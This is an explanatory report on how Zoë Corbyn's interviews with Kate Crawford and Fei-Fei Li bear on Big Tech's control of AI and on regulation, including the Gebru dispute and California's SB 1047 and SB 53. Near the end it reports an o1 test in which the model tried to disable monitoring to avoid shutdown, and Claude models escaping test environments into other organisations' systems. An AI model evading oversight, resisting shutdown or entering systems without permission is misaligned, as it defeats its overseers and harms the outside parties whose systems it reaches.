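# Corporate power and regulation in Zoë Corbyn's AI journalism

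## Who is Zoë Corbyn, and which of her interviews concern corporate power?

Zoë Corbyn is a freelance journalist from Perth, Western Australia, who covers science, technology and higher education, and much of her work appears in the Guardian and the Observer. Two of her interviews concern the power over artificial intelligence (AI) held by Big Tech, the few largest technology companies, chiefly Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. "Microsoft's Kate Crawford: 'AI is neither artificial nor intelligent'" appeared in June 2021. Crawford, who works for Microsoft, studies the social effects of AI. In November 2023 Corbyn published an interview with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford University computer scientist who built ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision in the 2010s. The headline describes Li as an "AI pioneer" and quotes her as "more concerned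 about the risks that are here and now".

This report does not draw on the text of either interview because the Guardian's pages were inaccessible. The titles, bylines and dates come from search listings. The evidence for Crawford's and Li's views on companies and regulation is their own work and what they have told other interviewers. This is enough to compare the two, but not to judge Corbyn's questioning, such as whether she pressed Crawford on working for Microsoft or Li on her time at Google.

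### Corbyn's reporting

Corbyn trained as a chemist at Murdoch University in Perth, then took a master's degree in science communication at Imperial College London. She reported for Research Fortnight, a magazine about research funding and policy, and joined Times Higher Education, a British weekly for universities, in September 2007, according to a career note in *The Thrall of the Citation Index* (2009). She moved from London to San Francisco and went freelance in May 2010, a date given in Live Forever Club's directory entry *Zoe Corbyn*. The entry names Nature, New Scientist, the Financial Times and The Lancet among her other outlets. It also lists a May 2022 Observer interview, unrelated to AI, with Morgan Levine, a specialist in ageing who was moving to the company Altos Labs.

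Corbyn covered research policy before the technology industry, reporting on who pays for science, who measures it and who gains from it. Her longest openly available piece on private power is about publishers. In *A threat to scientific communication*, Corbyn (2009) asked whether a few elite journals, including Nature, Science, Cell and The Lancet, had become too powerful. She put the number of peer-reviewed journals at about 25,000 and their combined turnover at at least $5 billion a year. But the power she described came less from revenue than from the journals' influence on careers. Universities hired scientists and funders backed them partly based on where they had published, so scientists shaped their work to please a handful of editors.

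Much of the feature turns on one number, the Journal Impact Factor, which the information company Thomson Reuters then owned. For 2008 the calculation runs:

$$\text{impact factor} = \frac{\text{citations in 2008 to anything the journal published in 2006 and 2007}}{\text{citable items the journal published in 2006 and 2007}}$$

If a journal published 200 citable items in those two years and they drew 1,000 citations in 2008, its impact factor is 5. If Thomson Reuters then reclassifies 50 of the 200 as not citable (news pieces, for example), citations to those 50 still count in the numerator, but the denominator falls to 150 and the score rises to 6.7 with no change in the journal. James Testa, a vice-president at the company, confirmed in a box beside Corbyn's article that Thomson Reuters alone decided what went into the denominator. He presented this as a safeguard, since the company never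 negotiated the figure with publishers, and subscribers could look up the result.

Two of Corbyn's interviewees objected to private ownership of measures of academic quality. Peter Murray-Rust, a Cambridge chemist, wanted universities to take control of the measures that rank them. Richard Horton, editor of The Lancet, complained that a privately owned system was "deeply distorting public money" and thought that any measure of quality should belong to the public sector. Graham Taylor of the Publishers Association argued instead that scientists had chosen to treat journal brands as marks of quality. Peter Lawrence, a Cambridge zoologist and fierce critic of the journals, partly agreed with Taylor. He blamed the companies selling metrics and the funding bureaucrats, but mostly the scientists who had gone along.

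The disagreement affects which remedy would work. If a company's power comes from owning something that everyone needs, the remedy is to regulate the owner or build a public alternative. If it comes from the habits of the people who rely on the company, they could withdraw it at any time, and a law aimed at the company would not address the cause. Corbyn did not choose between these accounts. By a rough count, she quoted six critics and three people who spoke for publishers or for the metrics business. In a blog post titled *THE article* (2009), Murray-Rust called her article balanced, though he added that publishers might think differently. He was one of her sources and an open opponent of publishers' copyright rules, so his praise is limited evidence of balance. Still, a campaigner who wanted an ally might have complained about the space she gave to Thomson Reuters.

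Her news reporting from the same years deals with how money and rewards affect research. In November 2009 the British government wanted to base research funding partly on the work's effect on society and the economy, and the research councils had begun to ask applicants to state the potential economic impact of their work. Corbyn (2009) reported the backlash in *Managers and scholars divided as resistance grows to impact agenda*. Forty-eight academics, including ten Nobel laureates, had joined the protest in writing, and institutions admitted that they had failed to persuade their own staff to support the policy.

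Three years later, in the Nature article *Misconduct Is the Main Cause of Retractions in Life-Sciences Journals*, Corbyn described a survey of all 2,047 articles that the PubMed database listed as retracted by May 2012. Earlier surveys had relied on the journals' own retraction notices. Where a notice was vague or incomplete, this one used outside evidence, such as investigations by the US Office of Research Integrity. The researchers attributed 43% of the retractions to fraud or suspected fraud, 14% to duplicate publication, 10% to plagiarism and only 21% to error. Earlier estimates of the share due to error had been one and a half to three times as high. Ferric Fang, who led the survey, suspected that the rewards for publishing in leading journals drove some of the fraud, but told Corbyn that closer scrutiny of those journals might also explain the pattern. The gap between the old and new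 figures is a reason for caution when institutions report on their own failures, and this applies to technology companies as much as to journals.

Of Corbyn's 2012 reports, *Facebook Experiment Found to Boost U.S. Voter Turnout* comes closest to the subject of Big Tech. It covers an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 congressional elections. The researchers estimated that a single election-day message sent about 340,000 extra people to the polls, roughly one for every 180 users in the experiment. Among a user's Facebook contacts, only the closest friends influenced whether that person voted. A company that can reach tens of millions of people at once can shift a real election by a margin no individual user would notice. Outside researchers could not have run the study without Facebook's cooperation, and some of the researchers worked at the company.

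### Kate Crawford

Crawford, born in 1974, is an Australian scholar with a doctorate from the University of Sydney. She is a principal researcher at Microsoft Research. In 2017 she founded the AI Now Institute at New York University with Meredith Whittaker, who was then working at Google. The institute studies the social consequences of AI, and Crawford was formerly its director of research.

Kate Crawford's best-known projects trace AI products back to what went into them. *Anatomy of an AI System*, made with the artist Vladan Joler, is a large map and essay about the minerals, labour and ecological cost behind a single Amazon Echo, the voice-controlled speaker. *Training Humans*, a 2019 exhibition in Milan with the artist Trevor Paglen, displayed the photographs that engineers use to train AI systems, to show how those systems absorb prejudice. Critics pointed out that the exhibition itself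 used pictures of people's faces without their informed consent.

*Atlas of AI* (Yale University Press, 2021) extends the method to the whole industry. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who writes on responsible AI, summarises the book in *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Crawford starts at the mines that supply metals for hardware, then turns to warehouses where people work at the pace of an automated system, and then to the low-paid workers who label data. She concludes that AI is not a neutral or universal technique, because it takes on the social, political and economic circumstances of the people who build it, use it and mostly control it.

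The headline of Corbyn's interview summarises the thesis of Crawford's book, that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent. Crawford calls AI "not artificial" because it consists of metal, electricity and human work, which is a matter of record. Her claim that it is not intelligent is a judgement about what the software can do, and it has become much harder to defend since she made it in 2021, before ChatGPT. Her argument about corporate power needs only the first claim. If AI depends on mines, data centres and labelling work, then whoever can pay for those things decides what gets built, however clever the resulting system is.

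She works for Microsoft, one of the companies she writes about. Her job title alone doesn't show whether Microsoft tolerates criticism or whether she leaves things out about the company.

### Fei-Fei Li

Li was born in Beijing in 1976, studied at Princeton and received her doctorate from the California Institute of Technology in 2005. Her field is computer vision, the branch of AI concerned with recognising what is in an image. She joined Stanford, and took leave in 2017 and 2018 to be chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business. In 2019 she helped found Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which she was co-directing when she spoke to Corbyn. She co-founded a company, World Labs, in 2024. Her former doctoral students include Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Timnit Gebru, who became one of the best-known critics of Big Tech.

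Stanford HAI's short notice of the 2023 interview, *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li*, says that Li discussed why existential worries were not her priority and how she tries to make the technology improve the human condition. These worries, that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently wreck its future, had been at the centre of public argument all that year. The notice places Li on one side of a debate about priorities. Someone who ranks present harms first could still want strict rules for the most capable models, or hardly any rules at all, so the headline reveals little about her views on regulation.

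Li built ImageNet, an image dataset that became one of the raw materials of modern AI. Crawford has asked who sorted its images, by what categories and with whose permission. In 2019 Paglen and Crawford released ImageNet Roulette, a website where visitors could upload a photograph of themselves and see how a model trained on ImageNet's categories of people would label it. Some of the labels were racist or otherwise insulting. That September the ImageNet team, which included Li, announced that it would remove about 600,000 images of people, and said it had been working on the problem for a year. It is hard to know how much the website hastened the decision.

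### Data, compute and talent

Arguments about the power of AI companies mostly come down to three inputs.

*Data* are the examples a model learns from, such as text, images and recordings of what people do. *Compute* is the computing power used to train and run the model. *Talent* is the small number of people who know how to design such systems and get them to work. *Concentration* here means that a few companies hold most of at least one of these inputs.

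ImageNet shows how they fit together. Li's team collected more than 14 million pictures and hired tens of thousands of workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, to check what each one showed. The labelling labour that Crawford writes about therefore went into Li's dataset too. From 2010 the team ran an annual contest in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting millions of numerical settings until its answers improve. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The Toronto team had trained it for under a week on two graphics chips of the kind sold to video-game players. The data were free to researchers, the compute cost about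 as much as a good home computer, and the talent was three people at a university. Google bought their start-up the following year.

The cheap part did not last. A common rule of thumb for language models puts the arithmetic operations needed for training at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable settings in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it learns from. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion settings and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A single chip that sustained a hundred trillion operations a second would need a century to finish. Developers use thousands of chips at once instead, and someone has to buy or rent them. Because $N$ and $D$ multiply, doubling both the model and its data takes four times the compute. A university that holds excellent data but cannot pay for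 chips is therefore stuck, and so is a rich company with chips and nothing to train on.

The inputs also differ as property, which matters for regulation. Any number of people can use the same dataset at once, as they did with ImageNet, unless its owner keeps it private or the law forbids copying. A chip can do only one person's work at a time, and an inspector could visit the building that houses it. No one can own talented people, and they can resign.

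## Who controls AI's data, computing power and talent, and does company money shape research?

### Crawford's supply chains

In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford traces the supply chains of data, computing power and talent. She covers lithium mines, warehouses, labelling work, the energy that data centres use, and the photographs and text that companies and universities collected without asking anyone. She also describes how governments buy from the same industry, as the Pentagon did for Project Maven, a programme for analysing drone footage. Google worked on it until its employees objected.

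Crawford told MIT Technology Review (2021) that most writing on AI had treated it as purely technical and somehow neutral, and the inventory is her response. She connects the inventory to power through money, citing "the capital required to build AI at scale", which few organisations have, in a passage that a reader copied into a forum post, *Recommended book*. Another reader's notes, *atlas of ai* (2021), quote her phrase for the result, a "registry of power". She has since told Renewable Matter, a sustainability magazine, that recent changes in AI have concentrated power in ever fewer hands.

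The argument also needs the premise that depending on a resource gives a company power only if it can keep others from using it. Google does not own the lithium, and anyone with a credit card can hire workers on Mechanical Turk, as Li's team did. Much of the training text was also open. GPT-3's largest source was Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. Crawford is therefore strongest on who bears the burdens of AI, and less precise about which part of the supply chain gives a company control. The most likely source of control is one she mentions only briefly, the capital to buy everything at once and in bulk.

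### Li's case for public investment

In November 2023, Fei-Fei Li said in MIT Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says* that a single large model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, "making it impossible for academia". She named the technology industry's growing dominance as one of AI's major risks and called for public laboratories like CERN, the particle-physics centre that European governments fund jointly because no university could build its accelerators alone.

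Li explained her reasons more fully in a spring 2024 interview in Issues in Science and Technology, *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*. She said the public sector trains people, tests products and produces knowledge that may take decades to yield benefits. Most people cannot explain how ibuprofen works, she said, but they trust it because public and private bodies have both tested it. She wants universities to test AI in the same way, and said that her Stanford institute compared language models but lacked the resources to do it as well as it wished.

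Li's main proposal is the National AI Research Resource, a shared American pool of computing power, data and training for academic and non-profit researchers. She sat on the federal task force that designed it. In January 2023 the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation began a pilot a year later, and a bill to establish the full version was before Congress when Li gave the interview. Although the resource is meant to be a public alternative, the pilot ran partly on computing power donated by companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft.

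Crawford's and Li's arguments conflict more than their shared worry about Big Tech suggests. Li's remedy would widen access without addressing Crawford's complaint, because a public laboratory would still buy chips made from the same minerals and could train on the same photographs taken without consent. Paying miners and labellers properly and asking permission for data would make models more expensive and shut universities out further, unless governments covered the extra cost.

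Public institutions can also build large models. Two Swiss federal universities and the country's national supercomputing centre built one, Apertus, and released its data and training process along with the model. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, that takes roughly $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about twenty times the total for GPT-3, the best commercial model of 2020. Apertus does not compete with the leading models of its own time, and its makers never meant it to. It may be enough for some of what Li wants, such as training students or studying how models behave. To test the newest commercial models, however, researchers need access to the models themselves, which more chips would not give them.

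### Spending and pay

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, make a case similar to Li's. In *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (2026), a Nature essay that Schneier reposted as *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, they argue that company money is draining universities of AI researchers. They write that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion in 2025 "on building artificial-intelligence tools" and would spend $650 billion in 2026.

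The size is about right, but the description is too narrow, because the 2025 counts cover capital spending on buildings and equipment of every kind. Bloomberg counted $359 billion for 2025, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), an investor's running tally, gives $416.4 billion. Amazon spent $134.7 billion, of which $96.5 billion went to its cloud business, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The other $38 billion went to the rest of Amazon, including its delivery network, and the cloud business has many customers who do nothing with AI. The $650 billion matches a forecast in Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026), which also covers capital spending.

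That forecast is already too low. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, lists the plans as of the end of October 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. At that rate, the four companies together spend the equivalent of the task force's $2.6 billion in about 31 hours. They are also reserving future supply. Fitzgerald (2026), in the October edition of *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Alphabet has $924 billion in purchase commitments. These figures are the strongest evidence for Crawford's claim about command of resources at scale. She did not discuss a weakness, however, which is that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in, and they cannot do that indefinitely.

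Sanders and Schneier write that Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Press reports support that figure, but as a maximum. According to The Star's *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times story, Mark Zuckerberg first offered Matt Deitke, aged 24, about $125 million in stock and cash, and Deitke declined. IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta*, citing the same Times account, reports that Zuckerberg then met him and Meta returned with an offer of "up to" $250 million, which he accepted. Part of the package was stock, so its value depends on Meta's share price. Deitke came to Meta from a start-up he had helped to found, so he is a poor example of a university losing its staff.

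*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on universities. It links publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. The main results given here come from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*. Industry employed 48% of the researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. Over the same period, pay for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, and pay for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000, in 2015 dollars. Young academics moved mostly to established firms, which the economists define as at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. In 2019 that definition included Microsoft, Amazon and Google but excluded Facebook, founded in 2004, so "established firms" is only a rough stand-in for Big Tech.

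Sanders and Schneier also cite a model from *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025). In it, researchers about five years into their careers with some of the most cited work were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This compares an extreme group with an ordinary one, and the ratio doesn't show what share of either group left. If one veteran in 10,000 left each year, one in 100 of the highly cited younger researchers would leave.

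Computing power is the most concentrated of the three inputs, and talent has been growing more concentrated for two decades. The evidence that data is concentrated is weaker. Companies hold records of what their users click, write and buy that no outsider can copy, but nobody has measured that advantage the way economists have measured pay.

### Company names on research papers

If most AI researchers work for companies, companies will appear throughout the literature. Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (December 2025) gathered the evidence in *Irresponsible AI*. All four work at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They write as campaigners as well as reviewers, and trace the harms of AI to Big Tech's need for growth and ultimately to capitalism. They do not explain how they searched for studies or which ones they left out, and most of their figures on research stop by 2020.

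The figures are still useful. The share of new AI doctorates in the US and Canada going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in 2020. Seven of the twelve board members of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had corporate affiliations in 2025. In the review's best-known statistic, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues write that papers with Big Tech authors rose from 13% to 47% of publications at NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, between 2008/09 and 2018/19. But those numbers come from a 2022 study in which Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from the two conferences, so they describe the most influential work rather than all publications. Google had authors on 167 of all 1,428 papers at NeurIPS in 2019, or 12%, according to another count in the review.

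Company funding is also distinct from company authorship. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked for funders in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten conferences. Industry funded under 2% of papers in 2015, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. These shares are minimums, because authors forget to thank funders and seldom mention salaries. A paper by Google staff that acknowledges no funder would count as unfunded, which makes any comparison of papers by funding less reliable.

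Industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or non-profit money and 10 for unfunded ones. Some of the other results are less reliable. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. They calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h-index (the largest number $h$ such that $h$ papers have at least $h$ citations each) by its number of papers. This ratio shrinks as a group grows, even when the quality of the papers stays the same, and the publicly funded group was five times as large. They also read a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations as 13.3% of the variance, but the share of variance is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%.

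The title also claims "greater insularity" for industry-funded papers, which cite one another slightly more than average. But by the same measure, the other two groups had an even stronger bias towards citing papers from their own group.

### How money could bend research, and the Gebru case

A company could usually make published research more favorable to it without telling anyone what to conclude. It can fund work on bigger models and leave researchers who study their harms to find money elsewhere. It can lend chips to projects it likes, and a professor who will need those chips again next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Students notice which thesis topics lead to seven-figure jobs. A company has more direct control over its own employees because it can read their manuscripts before anyone outside does. Researchers will accept lower pay for the freedom to publish.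 Sanders and Schneier cite studies in which companies filled jobs that allowed publication at salaries about 20% lower.

The best-documented dispute over that freedom took place at Google. Timnit Gebru, who had been Li's doctoral student, led the company's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In autumn 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, with the linguist Emily Bender and other colleagues. They warned about the energy used in training, text collections too big to check for racist and sexist material, and readers who mistake fluent output for understanding. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

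By Gebru's account, Google approved the paper, then told her in November to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Managers would not say who had objected. She replied with conditions, including that Google explain who had reviewed the paper and how, and said she would agree a leaving date if it refused. She also criticised the company's record on diversity in an email to an internal group for women and their allies. In early December, while she was on holiday, Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

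Jeff Dean, then head of AI research at Google, gave a different account in an email to staff that he later made public. He said the paper had been submitted for review a day before its deadline, although the company asked for two weeks. According to Dean, reviewers found that it ignored relevant work, such as research on more efficient models and ways to reduce bias. He wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, and that Google would not meet them and respected her decision to leave. In its message to Gebru, Google also said that parts of her email to the women's group were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

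Both sides agree that Google did not want its employees' names on the paper as written, and that the content was part of the reason. The question of bias depends less on whether Gebru resigned than on whether Google would have stopped a flattering paper with the same gaps and the same late submission. Some evidence suggests that it would not have. Other Google researchers said publicly that reviewers had normally checked their papers for company secrets, not for missing citations. Later that December, Jeffrey Dastin and Paresh Dave of Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" that year, and that managers had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three papers.

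The paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the most discussed in the field, largely because of the dispute. If the aim was to suppress the paper, the attempt failed completely. But the public heard about the dispute only because Gebru refused to back down. Cases where an author quietly drops a paper can't be counted, because they leave no public record.

### Criticism from inside, and how to test for influence

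Companies also pay for work that criticises them. Crawford was at Microsoft Research when she published *Atlas of AI*, and she has continued to attack the concentration of power in the industry. Her case is evidence against the idea that a company salary keeps researchers silent, but it is weaker evidence that Microsoft would tolerate any criticism, because many of the book's main corporate examples come from Amazon and Google, and a book about the whole industry doesn't threaten any particular product.

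In 2018, while Gebru was at Microsoft Research, she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft's product misclassified none of the lighter-skinned men in their sample and 20.8% of the darker-skinned women. Microsoft let Gebru publish this damaging result about its own software, but two years later Google tried to take its name off her paper on language models. The companies may have had different cultures, or Google may have had more at stake, since language models were becoming central to its business while face analysis was a sideline for Microsoft. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

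Studies with larger samples face selection bias. Companies hire and fund people who already do well-cited work on subjects that interest them, so company-funded papers would look different even if the money changed nothing. Researchers therefore need to compare people who were alike until chance or a narrow decision separated them. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) did this for hiring by comparing authors whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar authors whose papers it had rejected. They found that acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years.

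Miserocchi and colleagues also found that people who moved published less, which meant about 1,000 fewer AI papers a year and 2,000 fewer in other areas of computer science. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who left universities for good wrote 65% fewer papers a year and took out far more patents. Comparing accepted and rejected papers isolates the effect of a paper on hiring, but it cannot by itself prove that the new job caused the drop in publishing. Still, the two studies agree, and they suggest a different harm from the one in the Gebru case. Company money may do more to keep research from being published than to slant the research that is.

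A similar design could test for slant. Funders could allot scarce chips by lottery among qualified applicants, then compare what the winners and losers chose to study. Google's new review in 2020 offers another opening. Let $G$ be the share of Google's language-model papers that report a serious flaw in the technology, and $O$ the same share for other company laboratories. The estimated effect of the review is

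$$(G_{2021} - G_{2019}) - (O_{2021} - O_{2019})$$

If, hypothetically, Google's share fell from 20% to 12% while the others' fell from 20% to 18%, the estimate would be a drop of six percentage points. This method assumes that Google would otherwise have followed the same path as its rivals. It also could not distinguish authors softening their papers from critics leaving, unless the analyst tracked individuals. The most useful record would be a laboratory's log of every manuscript its staff submitted for approval, including the changes reviewers demanded and the papers that were never published.

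## What regulation do the interviewees want, and what has been adopted?

Kate Crawford wants the law to stop particular uses of AI, above all software that is supposed to read people's emotions. Fei-Fei Li has mostly asked for disclosure and independent testing, and in 2024 she opposed a California bill aimed at the most capable models. Neither thinks companies should be left to regulate themselves, though Li views them more favorably.

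### Crawford on emotion recognition

Crawford made her most specific proposal in Nature in April 2021, two months before Corbyn's interview with her appeared. When the article came out, she wrote online of "the urgent need to regulate emotion recognition tech", according to NDTV. Technology companies had been selling this software to schools and employers during the pandemic. Her example, in a passage that Mind Matters (2021) reprinted, was 4 Little Trees, a Hong Kong program that analyses children's faces while they do classwork. It classifies each child's expression as happiness, anger, fear or another emotion, and also estimates motivation and forecasts grades.

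Her first objection is scientific. Such programs draw on the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that a few basic emotions show on the face in much the same way everywhere. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and other psychologists reviewed the research and found that angry people scowl less than a third of the time. People also scowl when they are concentrating. Even with a sharper camera, a program that treats a scowl as anger would miss most of the angry pupils and mislabel some who were concentrating.

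Crawford asked for legal protection against unproven uses of emotion-recognition tools in education, health care, employment and criminal justice. She compared them to the polygraph, which American police and the military used for decades despite weak evidence that it worked. Her proposal would restrict how companies' systems are used, so a company could still train any model it liked but could not sell a school a tool to read its pupils' feelings.

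The AI Now Institute, which Crawford co-founded, had already called for legislation in 2019. It wanted regulators to keep emotion detection out of any decision that seriously affects a person's life. Sophos News (2019) reported Crawford's warning that employers used the technology in hiring and that it was also used to decide who needed pain medication.

In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford dismisses companies' ethics codes because they let companies decide what counts as ethical for everyone else. Microsoft, her own employer, provides a partial counterexample. In June 2022 it announced that it would withdraw emotion detection from its commercial face-analysis service, citing the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are. No law required the withdrawal, but other sellers did not have to follow, and Microsoft remained free to reverse the decision.

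### Li and the California bills

In 2024, Li told Issues in Science and Technology, "By policy I don't mean regulation exclusively." She also counted public computing power as policy. She wanted attention to AI's harms in health care, education, manufacturing and finance. Crawford might have named much the same fields, apart from manufacturing.

Li's views became more controversial that August over a California bill, SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, wanted developers of the largest models to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care that it did not cause a catastrophe such as a mass-casualty attack. The bill covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train.

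In an op-ed for Fortune (2024), Li argued that the bill would cripple academic research. Students learn from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained settings for anyone to download. Li said developers might stop publishing models if they had to be able to switch them off, and that universities already had less data and computing power than Big Tech. She also complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. But in the closing passage, which Fortune China (2024) also published in translation, she called legislation essential to safe AI and offered to work with Wiener on a better bill.

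No university was near the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. GPT-3 took about one three-hundredth of that, and Apertus, the Swiss public model, about a sixteenth. Li's argument therefore depends on what companies such as Meta would have done with their open models. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood the latest version, the shutdown rule did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) also described amendments that limited key duties to models "controlled by the developer". It described a $10 million threshold below which someone who adapted a model did not take on a developer's duties.

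This addresses the complaint about the off switch better than the complaint about responsibility, because developers still had to take reasonable care over the cheaper adaptations that other people made. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley said that open-source developers could hardly track such changes, and that the amendments still left them a significant burden. Nobody knows how many would have stopped publishing.

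Li's opinion was influential. Eight members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and Fortune (2024) described them as siding with her. In *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that neither Fortune nor the politicians had mentioned Li's billion-dollar start-up or its backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against the bill. These ties don't make her argument wrong, but readers should have known about them.

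Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and, as CalMatters reported, formed an expert group at the same time. Li was one of its three leaders. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their data, safety practices and testing. Outside researchers who test models and employees who report dangers would get legal protection, and a reporting system would collect harms that appear after release. Existing regulators could deal with many of those harms, and new powers would fill the gaps.

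Bommasani and colleagues use historical examples to argue against relying on companies' word. Tobacco companies paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed those harms. ExxonMobil's scientists modelled global warming well, yet the company told the public that the science was uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues do not assume that AI companies have the same motives, but they conclude that disclosure is not enough without someone independent to check it.

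Li is one of many contributors, so the report shows what she was willing to endorse more than what she would have written alone. The group took no position on any particular bill, and the report leaves out AI's effects on workers and the environmental harm from data centres, two of the main subjects of Crawford's book.

In September 2025 Newsom signed a successor, SB 53. It requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but not to hire outside auditors. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Amazon spent on buildings and equipment every four minutes in 2025. The law also protects whistleblowers.

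### Present harms or catastrophic risk?

Li told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that she respected worries about human extinction but found misinformation, lost jobs, bias and invasions of privacy "more pressing and urgent". Her language had hardened by February 2025. Before a summit in Paris, she wrote that policy should rest on "science, not science fiction" and avoid "the distraction of far-fetched scenarios", according to Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on ‘science’*. After the summit she told Stanford HAI that governments "must be pragmatic".

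The case for putting present harms first is that their victims can be counted and that courts and regulators already know how to handle discrimination or fraud. Sarah Myers West, managing director of AI Now, adds a political argument. The institute quotes her as saying that OpenAI asked for regulation of artificial general intelligence or of models above some threshold, "excluding everything that they already have out in commercial use". On this view, companies support rules about future models to prevent rules about the ones they sell now. Crawford had left the institute's leadership by then and may not share West's argument, though it fits Crawford's concern with products already in use.

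Supporters of frontier rules answer that regulators should not wait for proof of harms that cannot be corrected afterwards. A regulator can fine a lender for a biased model and make it compensate the applicants, but nobody can compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, supported SB 1047, calling it a "positive and reasonable step" that would encourage safety research (Bengio, 2024).

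The evidence only partly supports Li's ranking. Bommasani and colleagues, following an international scientific review, put bias and privacy violations among the harms with clear evidence. They put large-scale job losses in a less certain group, alongside biological attacks and loss of control, meaning AI systems that act harmfully outside human direction. Job losses, which Li listed as an urgent problem, were therefore about as speculative at the time as the risks she wanted to set aside.

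Evidence on loss of control has also grown. Bommasani and colleagues describe a test in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable monitoring in 5% of runs, after evaluators made it appear that the model was being watched and would be shut down for pursuing its goal. They thought such results probably showed no immediate danger. By September 2026, however, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. These cases are far less serious than human extinction, but they mean that loss of control can no longer fairly be described as "science fiction".

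West's charge that companies prefer frontier rules needs amending too, because OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a frontier bill that left nearly all existing products alone. A leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 fits a broader version of the charge, that companies favour weak rules of any kind. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought the draft might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

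The main objection to West's alternative, rules that cover every product, is the cost to small developers and universities. Lemley said of SB 1047 that "the Googles of the world" could set up compliance systems far more easily than start-ups. The problem is worse for rules with no size threshold, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If an audit cost $1 million, it would add 1% to the budget of a $100 million model and 50% to that of a $2 million one.

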